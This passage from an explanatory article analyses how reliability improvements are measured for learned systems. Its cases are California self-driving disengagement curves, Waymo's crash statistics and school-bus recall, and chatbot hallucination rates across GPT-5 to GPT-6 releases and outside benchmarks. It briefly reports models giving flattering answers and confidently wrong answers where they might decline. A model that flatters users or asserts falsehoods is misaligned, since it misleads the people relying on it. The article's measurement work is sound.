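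That early rise is uncertain, because the Musa-Okumoto curve, which cannot rise, fitted almost equally well. The researchers compared the curves using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines closeness of fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and a difference of less than about 2 means very little. For Waymo, the Gompertz curve scored 2769.70, the Musa-Okumoto 2769.78 and the Weibull 2770.60. So two years and 2.7 million miles of data were not enough to determine whether Waymo's disengagements would eventually run out or continue indefinitely, which is the most important question for a long forecast.

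The spline scored 13 points better than any of these curves for Waymo and 19 points better for Pony AI, which suggests that the real rates did not follow any simple curve. Still, the standard curves stayed within the spline's 95% confidence band for Waymo, Cruise and Zoox. In the researchers' simulations, however, the band was too narrow for fleets of fewer than about 200 cars, and only Cruise had a larger fleet.

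### What a disengagement measures

Even a model that fit the records perfectly would describe only disengagements, which are a poor measure of safety. Whether a driver takes over depends on the driver and the company's instructions as well as on the software. A company could halve its rate by telling drivers to wait a little longer before they intervene, and its cars would be no safer and probably less safe. A takeover to avoid a pedestrian counts the same as one to avoid a plastic bag. If the car does something dangerous and the driver doesn't react, no disengagement is recorded.

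*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) rejects the disengagement rate as an indicator of safety, and distinguishes disengagements that the car initiates, after detecting a fault or a dangerous situation, from the rest. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reviews earlier research in which automatic disengagements tended to fall as companies gained experience, while the rate of manual takeovers stayed high. The review attributes the high takeover rate to drivers' lack of trust in the technology. The drivers may also have been seeing dangers that the software missed, and a count of takeovers can't distinguish between the two explanations.

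Comparing companies is even harder because they test on different roads. Cruise and Zoox tested in San Francisco, which has far more junctions, cyclists and double-parked vans per mile than a suburb. The records used in these studies don't give the car's speed or the type of road. Critics also say the wording of California's rules makes the reports less clear and useful than they could be. The December 2017 change affected only how precisely companies dated each event. But a change in what counts as a disengagement could look like a change in the cars, so anyone who extends the series beyond 2019 has to check each year's rules. Crashes measure safety more directly, but a company has to drive many more miles to record enough of them to analyse.

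### How far ahead the curves can predict

A panel of the US National Academies reviewed reliability growth models for the Department of Defense, which uses them to plan tests, track progress and make forecasts. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth Models* (2015), a chapter of the panel's report, warns that the models generally treat design improvements as the only thing that changes from one test to the next. In its example, engineers test a system in the cold, fix several faults, and then test it in the heat. The failure rate may rise even though the system has fewer faults. A company that moves its test cars from quiet suburbs to a city centre changes its test conditions in much the same way.

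The panel accepted growth models for planning, if the assumed speed of improvement was plausible, and for tracking, if engineers checked the assumptions. It did not support using them for forecasting without a comprehensive validation, which it expected would regularly show that the models fail "past the very near future". The report's chapter on software, *Software Reliability Growth* (National Research Council, 2015), concluded that the models were of "at best, limited use" for prediction, mainly because corrections sometimes introduce new defects.

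Short-term forecasts may still be useful. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, pointed out that outsiders know too little about how self-driving software learns to choose the right growth model in advance. They therefore tried several models and checked each one's predictions against what happened next. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applied this approach to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. It also improved the forecasts by recalibration, which uses a model's past errors to adjust its next predictions. Recalibration needs frequent outcomes to check against, so it cannot improve forecasts of a failure that has never happened.

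### A failure rate with a floor

Most software reliability growth models imply that enough testing and repair will bring the failure rate as close to zero as anyone wants. In their review, Hong and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI, because a learned system may have intrinsic errors that nobody can remove. They describe a 1990 proposal by Bastani and Chen in which failures come from two independent processes, one whose rate falls as developers fix bugs and one whose rate stays constant.

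Bastani and Chen were thinking of older AI programs, which searched for plans instead of learning from data. Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995), in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, counted such a program as reliable if it could plan and carry out a response before a deadline. They noted that even a program with no bugs might fail, because its search could run out of time. A comparable case for a driverless car might be a child who runs out from behind a parked van, because no amount of training would let the sensors see the child early enough.

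A constant component can change a forecast drastically. Adding 0.5 failures per thousand miles to the earlier Crow-AMSAA example gives

failure intensity = 6t^(−0.4) + 0.5

| Cumulative miles | Without the constant | With the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 1.45 |
| 10 million | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 1 billion | 0.02 | 0.52 |

A tenfold cut now takes about 10,000 times the testing instead of 316 times, and a twentyfold cut is impossible. The two curves are hard to tell apart early on, since both fall steeply and then flatten. A developer who fitted the ordinary model to the first 100,000 miles could easily mistake a floor for slow progress and continue the same testing.

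The floor depends on the design, however, so a new design may lower it. Better sensors might detect the child sooner, and a larger network might handle scenes that the old one could not learn. The two-component model is most useful as a reason to ask, when progress slows, whether the current method can fix the remaining failures.

### When every release is retrained

Of the four assumptions behind the Jelinski-Moranda model, the assumption that all faults have equal failure rates matters least, because the power law and several other models do without it. The assumption of perfect repair clearly fails, because retraining usually corrects only some of the failures in a category and also produces negative flips. The Department of Defense also uses a model that allows for partial repair by giving each fix an effectiveness. If a fault causes one failure per thousand miles and the fix is 80% effective,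 the fault still causes 0.2 failures per thousand miles. Even this model shows steady reliability growth only if the fixes add no new types of failure.

The assumption that a system has a finite number of faults is also hard to defend, because each retraining can add new failures as well as remove old ones. The assumption that conditions of use stay the same fails whenever a company expands to a new city, though the company can correct for this if it records where each mile was driven.

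If each release is in effect a new system, it is safest to measure each one separately. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every retraining as a repair, recording the version with each failure, and treating old evidence as no longer valid once the model changes. This requires a lot of driving. Showing that a release has halved the failure rate takes about 47 failures on the old version. At Waymo's rate in late 2019, about 0.05 disengagements per thousand miles, that means 940,000 miles on each version, or more than eight months of driving by the whole fleet at its average pace over the two years. Counts as uneven as Waymo's would roughly double the required mileage. Any company that retrains before driving that far has to pool data across releases, as a growth model does.

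A curve fitted to pooled data describes the company's process for improving its software more than it describes any one version. If the same engineers, using the same fleet and methods, have cut the failure rate by about 7% a month for two years, they will probably cut it again next month. But this forecast assumes that the process stays the same, and a change of sensors, network design or city can make the failure rate higher or lower than forecast.

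## Waymo's crash rates and its school bus recall

Unlike the test cars in California's disengagement records, Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and federal rules require the company to report their crashes. Crashes are about as easy to count as any failure of a learned system, and Waymo can calculate a crash rate because it knows how many miles its cars have driven. By Waymo's figures, its taxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. But the taxis also drove past stopped school buses, and kept doing so after Waymo had identified a defect and released a fix.

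### The human benchmark

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers on a web page that it updates every few months. It takes its own crashes from the reports it files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, and sorts them by severity. The broadest class covers crashes in which anybody reported an injury, a narrower one covers those in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and the most serious covers those in which the police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury.

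These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault, so a crash isn't always a failure of Waymo's software. If another driver runs a red light and hits a Waymo, the crash still counts against Waymo. The advantage is that people agree much more readily on whether an airbag went off than on who was to blame.

The human figures come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Waymo then has to make the two sets of figures comparable.

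Waymo compares crashed vehicles per mile, rather than crashes per mile, because a crash between two human drivers counts two human-driven vehicles, while a crash between a Waymo and a human driver counts only one Waymo. In 2022 American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per million miles with the 1.9 figure would make its cars look much worse than they are.

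Crash rates also depend on location. Suppose human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their citywide average is 3.5. For a taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 6.5. Waymo adjusts for this by weighting each area's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there.

Finally, many human drivers never report their crashes to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

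By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The crash counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Severity | Waymo's crashes | Human benchmark for the same miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

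The estimated reduction in serious-injury crashes rests on only three crashes, and its 95% interval runs from about 85% to 99% if we treat the benchmark as exact. The estimates in the other two rows are more precise.

The percentages also depend on how often human drivers crash in each city. Waymo's injury crash rate was 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark differed much more, at 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

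Waymo's remaining crashes are mostly of different kinds from the ones it avoids. It had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, 96% fewer than the benchmark of 404 for human drivers. Its 88 front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below the benchmark and made up almost half of its injury crashes. In many of these, another driver may have hit the Waymo from behind, which better software can only partly prevent.

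### Objections to the comparison

The average human driver is an easy benchmark to beat because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars without modern safety equipment. A sober professional in a new car would presumably do better. Waymo replies that its comparison measures how its cars affect safety on the roads as they are now, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of people driving the latest cars.

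The adjustments are incomplete. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't correct for time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages. The correction for unreported injuries is a national estimate that may not suit each city. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Waymo's own staff did the analysis, but they have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and the company releases the data so that outsiders can repeat the calculations. The calculations are therefore unlikely to be rigged, though this doesn't show whether the benchmark is the right one.

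Still, none of these objections is nearly large enough to overturn the result. Waymo's cars would be no better than average only if the human airbag benchmark were more than five times too high.

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, argued in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a driverless car has to respect legal and ethical limits no matter how low its overall risk is. Waymo partly agrees, saying that its crash figures show a benefit but do not establish that the cars are "safe enough". It decides that through a separate review before each release.

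### Whether the crash rate is falling

All these figures are cumulative, so they cover both this year's software and software from years ago. Subtracting one data release from the next roughly separates the two. In March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes, 83% fewer airbag crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes over about 170 million miles. If the human benchmark was the same then as in June, those percentages imply the counts in the first column below. The second column shows what remains after the subtraction.

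| Severity | First 170 million miles | Next 101 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 (0.02 per million) | 0 |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 47 (0.28 per million) | 33 (0.33 per million) |
| Any reported injury | 116 (0.68 per million) | 67 (0.66 per million) |

The injury rate hardly changed. The airbag rate rose slightly, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time. The later period had no serious injuries, which is encouraging but weak evidence of improvement, since an unchanged rate would give the same result about one time in six.

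The subtraction is approximate because the mix of cities and the way crashes are counted both change. An older example on Waymo's page gives 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Subtracting that as well produces successive rates of 0.48, 0.13 and 0.33 per million miles. The fall and rise more likely reflect a change in the counting than a change in the driving. Release notes from Waymo (2025) list several such counting changes. In October 2024, the company began to include injuries of unknown severity. In 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, and Waymo stopped comparing crashes that caused only property damage.

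Waymo's data therefore support a consistently low crash rate but no detectable improvement over the latest period. Its software may well have improved by an amount too small to detect. Showing that a new version has halved the rate of airbag crashes takes about 160 million miles of driving on the old version, enough for about 47 such crashes. Waymo's cars were driving four million miles a week in March 2026, so each version would have to stay in use for about 40 weeks, and Waymo replaces its software much more often than that.

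### How many miles would prove a very low death rate

Deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving it would take to measure them in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. By the argument behind the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive

−ln(0.05) ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

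without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. To estimate the same rate to within 20% either way, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo's total is now within four million miles of RAND's 275 million, but RAND's test also requires that nobody die, and press reports describe at least two deaths in crashes that involved driverless Waymo cars. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck and killed him. Neither crash seems to have been Waymo's fault, but the national death rate includes deaths regardless of who was at fault.

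| Fatal crashes | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes in 271 million miles, an estimated rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a 95% upper limit of 2.3. The national figure is an imperfect comparison. It counts deaths across all vehicles, whereas Waymo's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, which is a stricter standard. But the national figure also includes fast rural roads, where crashes are more often fatal than on city streets.

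Two papers from 1993 explain why more testing doesn't easily solve this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered systems that must fail less than about once in a billion hours, which nobody can test for long enough. The usual alternative is to add redundant parts and calculate how often they would all fail together. If a car's cameras and laser sensors each miss a pedestrian once in 10,000 times, and they fail independently, both should miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million times. But heavy rain might blind both at once. Butler and Finelli pointed out that proving independence to the necessary precision would take as much testing as proving the whole system reliable.

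Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean record says about the future in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. For someone who starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system with t failure-free miles will complete another s without a failure is roughly

t ÷ (t + s)

A car with 100 million clean miles has only an even chance of driving the next 100 million cleanly. For a 95% chance, its clean record has to be nineteen times as long as the future period. They concluded that very high confidence has to rest partly on evidence other than testing, and that such evidence was usually too weak to support that confidence.

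Zhao and colleagues, in their 2019 study of road testing, tried to put a number on that other evidence. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks a developer for one modest statement of belief, such as "we are 90% sure that the death rate is below a tenth of the human rate". The belief might rest on simulation, track tests or the design of the system. Many detailed sets of beliefs fit such a statement, and the method uses whichever one makes the system look worst after the road test. If θ is the prior confidence that the rate is below a goal ε, and the car then drives n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

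θe^(−nε) ÷ [θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−np)]

With p at RAND's 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε at a tenth of that, 95% confidence requires these distances without a death:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Strong prior evidence cuts the required driving by almost three-quarters compared with RAND's figure, while weak prior evidence raises it. However, somebody has to justify the 90%. A death also makes the result much more pessimistic, because the most pessimistic beliefs that fit the statement then include a near-perfect car, which would almost never have had a fatal crash. To get a usable answer, Zhao and colleagues limit how good the car could be.

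All these calculations assume that the system doesn't change while the miles accumulate. In autumn 2025 one Waymo release, which contained the school bus defect, was in wide use for about nine weeks, at roughly two million miles a week. Even if no one died in those 18 million miles, that would rule out only rates above about 17 deaths per 100 million miles, fifteen times RAND's figure.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

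American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a small stop sign on the side of the bus, is extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident, known from a media report, but investigators thought there had probably been earlier ones.

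After the Atlanta case, the Austin Independent School District in Texas, which had cameras on all 519 of its buses, searched its footage. It found violations by Waymo cars going back to the first week of classes in August, as FOX 7 Austin reported in *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The bus drivers had not reported any of them.

Software flags possible violations, a contractor's staff review the video, and the school district's police decide whether to issue a citation. Each violation is a discrete failure with a legal definition and a recording, which most developers of learned systems don't have for their systems' failures.

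Waymo explained the defect in the recall notice it filed in December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then drive on to get out of the way. The defect was a regression because, according to Waymo, the feature had not caused this behaviour before.

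Waymo's engineers found the problem in October, after noticing that their cars were passing stopped buses more often. The company sent out a repair between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule, and later recalled all 3,067 affected vehicles. (The recall required no visit to a garage, since every car already had the new software.)

### Violations after the repair

On 20 November, Austin ISD's lawyers sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that counted 19 violations since August, about 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo told the school district that software updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that didn't have the updates yet. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused.

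In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, which makes later violations harder to excuse. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," the district's transport director told School Transportation News in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By mid-January the total had reached 24 violations.

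Waymo said its performance had improved materially, but the Austin figures are not enough to tell whether it had. The five extra violations came in roughly five school weeks, not counting about three weeks of holidays. At the old average of 1.5 a week, the district would have expected seven or eight. An unchanged rate would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time, and a halved rate would often produce five as well.

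One of the January cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't enforce them, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to one of Waymo's remote assistants, who advise the cars from a distance. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

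According to that account, a human assistant made the mistake when responding to a query from the car's software. Changing how the software trades off blocking a bus against waiting for it would not have prevented this. Waymo could retrain its assistants, show them better video, or stop the car from sending a query when it already detects a stop arm.

The early violations also suggest more than one cause. Austin's violations began in August, before the faulty release was in wide use. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the recalled behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. Even if Waymo had completely removed that cause, its cars might still have passed school buses.

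The failure category "passing a stopped school bus" is defined by what an observer sees. To avoid this failure, a car has to recognise the bus, read its lights and stop arm, predict what it will do, choose to wait, and sometimes get a correct answer from a person. A mistake at any of these steps looks the same on the bus's camera. Some of the steps rely on learned models, so a later update may bring back a failure that engineers thought they had fixed. A recall treats the category as one defect with one remedy, an approach much better suited to a mechanical fault such as a faulty brake hose.

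### The second federal investigation

NHTSA closed its first investigation on 6 November 2026 and opened a second, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

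The repair could have worked fairly well even though most of the violations came after it. Waymo's fleet roughly doubled its weekly mileage between October 2025 and March 2026. On school days, its cars probably drove about three times as many miles between the repair and the following summer as between August and the repair. With that much more driving, most violations would have come after the repair even if it had halved the number per mile.

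Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. In January 2026, the NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months, and it has not yet named a probable cause.

There is no public figure for how many times Waymo's cars have met a stopped school bus, although NHTSA demanded one in December 2025 in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo has said only that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and do better than human drivers. Human drivers in Austin illegally pass school buses more than 7,000 times a year, but they also meet far more buses than Waymo's cars do, so testing Waymo's claim requires the rate of illegal passes per encounter for both.

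Suppose Waymo's cars meet 3,000 stopped buses a week and pass one in a thousand of them illegally. To show that a repair had halved that rate, Waymo would need about 47,000 encounters on each version of the software, or nearly sixteen school weeks before the repair and another sixteen after it. This could be done within a school year, but only if Waymo's engineers made no other change that affected how the cars behave around buses, and the November repair included "other enhancements" to that behaviour.

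## False statements by chatbots, from GPT-5 to the models of late 2026

Waymo's school bus violations lack a published denominator, whereas false statements by chatbots have several possible ones, since a developer can divide by claims, by answers or by conversations. OpenAI has reported fewer factual errors with most of its main ChatGPT releases since August 2025, usually as a percentage reduction from an earlier model. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the unit, and also on the prompts, the grader and the earlier model. (Developers call a plausible false statement a "hallucination", though their exact definitions vary.)

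### Claims, answers and conversations

Suppose each factual claim a chatbot makes has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. The probability of at least one error is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, for an answer with 20 claims, and 63% for a conversation with five such answers. If the next release halves the error rate per claim, these probabilities fall to about 10% and 39%.

| Unit | Old release | New release | Reduction |
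|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that are false | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Answers of 20 claims with an error | 18.2% | 9.5% | 48% |
| Conversations of 100 claims with an error | 63.4% | 39.4% | 38% |

In practice, errors cluster. For example, a chatbot that confuses two people with the same name will get a whole paragraph wrong. Clustering means that fewer answers contain an error for the same error rate per claim. If every false claim came in an answer that was false throughout, only 1% of answers would contain an error instead of 18%. Calculating the rate per answer from the rate per claim, or the reverse, therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster.

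### GPT-5's figures

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical report published with that model, describes a test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access marked major and minor errors in the answers. OpenAI compared its fast model, gpt-5-main, with GPT-4o, and its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, with o3. The error rates come from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

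| Model | False claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

OpenAI reported that the share of claims that were false was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and the share of answers with a major error was 44% lower. A calculation using the last column shows that the same answers also contained 38% fewer false claims on average, partly because gpt-5-main made fewer claims overall. GPT-4o made about 7.8 claims per answer, of which 1.0 was false, while gpt-5-main made about 6.5, of which 0.63 were false.

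The choice of questions matters even more. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o3 gave wrong answers 46% of the time without web access and gpt-5-thinking 40%, a reduction of only 13%. On the ChatGPT prompts, false claims fell by 65%. On public sets of questions that call for long answers, OpenAI found over 80% fewer errors.

OpenAI checked the grader by having people judge the same claims, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That may well be true, since checking facts is tedious, but the 25% disagreement rate is much larger than the error rates in the table.

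An inaccurate grader can understate progress. Suppose it misses 20% of false claims and wrongly flags 3% of true ones. If the true error rates of two models were 10% and 2.5%, it would measure them as 10.7% and 4.9%, and a 75% reduction would look like 54%. A grader could exaggerate progress if it treats the two models differently, for instance by missing more false claims when the writing is more confident.

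### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Luna

The error rate has not fallen with every release. The news site AIgazine, reporting on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, gave false-claim rates of 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2's rate is 47% lower than GPT-5.1's and 27% lower than GPT-5's.

GPT-5 Thinking's rate of 1.1% is also about a quarter of the 4.5% that OpenAI had published for it a few months earlier, but its share of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. If AIgazine copied the figures correctly, changes to the test shifted the score by more than the next two releases did.

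OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gave results for conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per answer. Taken literally, the first figure means that at least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims in these conversations were false, since otherwise a 23% increase would put the share of correct claims above 100%. OpenAI may have meant that there were 23% fewer false claims.

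On that second reading, the two figures are consistent if answers came to contain about a quarter more claims. If an answer makes ten claims and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, 40% of answers contain at least one error. Cutting the error rate to 3.85% lowers that share to 32%, but with twelve or thirteen claims per answer it rises again to about 39%. A user of GPT-5.5 would then get more correct information but find an error in nearly as many answers as before.

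Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model for all ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a third set of prompts, representative of ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts. A language model with web access again graded the responses, and OpenAI measured error rates for both claims and answers. It warned that none of these rates reflects ordinary use of ChatGPT.

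| Release in 2026 | Baseline | Prompts | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5.4 | Flagged by users | 3% fewer answers with an error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes | 52.5% fewer false claims |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.3 Instant | Flagged by users | 37.3% fewer false claims |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | High-stakes | Error rate over 60% lower |
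| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | The other two sets | Error rate about 30% lower |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | All three sets | Error rate about 60% lower |

The August figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which doesn't specify whether they refer to claims or answers. The Decoder, a news site, reported that on the high-stakes prompts, answers with at least one error fell by 62% for Luna and 68% for Sol, and noted that nobody had independently verified this. Paying users got Sol and free users got Luna, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), so on questions that weren't high-stakes, the improvement for free users was about half as large.

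The flagged conversations probably make improvement look larger than it is. They consist of cases that earlier models got wrong, so a new model has many chances to correct old errors and few chances to fail where its predecessor succeeded. The larger image classifier in Yan and colleagues' experiment corrected 31% of the old one's errors but made enough new ones that the overall error rate fell by only 14.5%. OpenAI's other two sets have less of this problem and also show large reductions.

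Multiplying the successive reductions of 52.5% and 60% is valid only if the prompts, the grader and the middle model, GPT-5.5 Instant, stayed the same. If they did, 19% of GPT-5.3 Instant's errors on high-stakes prompts would remain, an 81% reduction across two releases. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June. Its August report compares Sol's handling of forbidden content with that of the June version, but for factual errors it names only "GPT-5.5 Instant", without specifying the version.

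In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* listed factuality among the new models' strengths. GPT-6 Luna reached ChatGPT's free users on 7 October, and on 29 October OpenAI updated it to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna.

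The update shortened answers to health questions by about 12%. Shorter answers normally contain fewer claims, and so fewer chances for error, which makes the increase in errors harder to excuse. OpenAI showed the increase only in a chart, without the percentages it usually gives for improvements.

### What HalluHard counts as a failure

Tests from outside OpenAI produce much higher error rates. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. The chatbot has to cite a source for its factual claims. A grader looks up the sources, reading the full text where it can, and counts a claim as a hallucination if the citation is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim.

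Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the test, had a failure rate of 30.2% on this measure with web search and 60.0% without it. GPT-5.2 Thinking failed 38.2% of the time with web search, almost fifty times the 0.8% reported from OpenAI's own test. Both models have since been succeeded by newer ones, so these rates are not current, but the gap between the two tests is still informative.

Part of the gap comes from harder questions. Half of the research questions, for example, concern papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The definition of failure is also stricter, because a true statement with the wrong source counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but described its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when its creators had chosen questions whose answers should not change. Web search cut Opus 4.5's rate of wrong citations on research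 questions from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still had content that the source didn't support.

The headline averages also mix two units. In law, research and medicine they use the share of claims, but in programming they use the share of whole answers that contain a made-up package, function or installation command.

| Claude Opus 4.5 | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
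| Legal cases | 44.8% of claims | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 84.0% of claims | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% of claims | 29.2% |
| Programming | 25.7% of answers | 29.0% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from research and medicine. The small rise in programming could easily be chance.

To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the first three subjects and checked five claims from each answer, or up to 1,500 claims per subject. If the claims were independent, the margin of error around a 30% rate would be about 2.3 percentage points. If claims in the same conversation had a correlation of 0.2, it would be 4.5 points. The claims are certainly correlated to some degree, since 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation.

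The grader seems reasonably good, though the evidence is limited. Two graduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers, all about research papers. The grader agreed with the students on 87.9% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim, and the students agreed with each other on 92.5%.

### Counting the questions a model declines

All these rates look better if a model says "I don't know" more often. AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions that the research company Artificial Analysis published in November 2025, deals with this by counting right, wrong and declined answers separately. Its main score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is not the share of all answers that are wrong:

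hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (questions − right answers)

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and 16% wrongly, and declines 4%. Its error rate is 16%, but its hallucination rate is 80% (16 ÷ 20), because it gave wrong answers to four in five of the questions it didn't answer correctly. A second model that answers 40% correctly and 12% wrongly, and declines 48%, has a hallucination rate of only 20% (12 ÷ 60), even though it answers half as many questions correctly as the first.

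In Artificial Analysis's early results, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had the highest accuracy on the test, at about 53%, but also a hallucination rate of about 88%. A headline could accurately describe it as the most knowledgeable model tested, or as one that nearly always gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't have the right one.

The same calculations work for the SimpleQA results in OpenAI's GPT-5 report, if every response that was neither right nor wrong was a refusal.

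| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, out of those not right | Right minus wrong |
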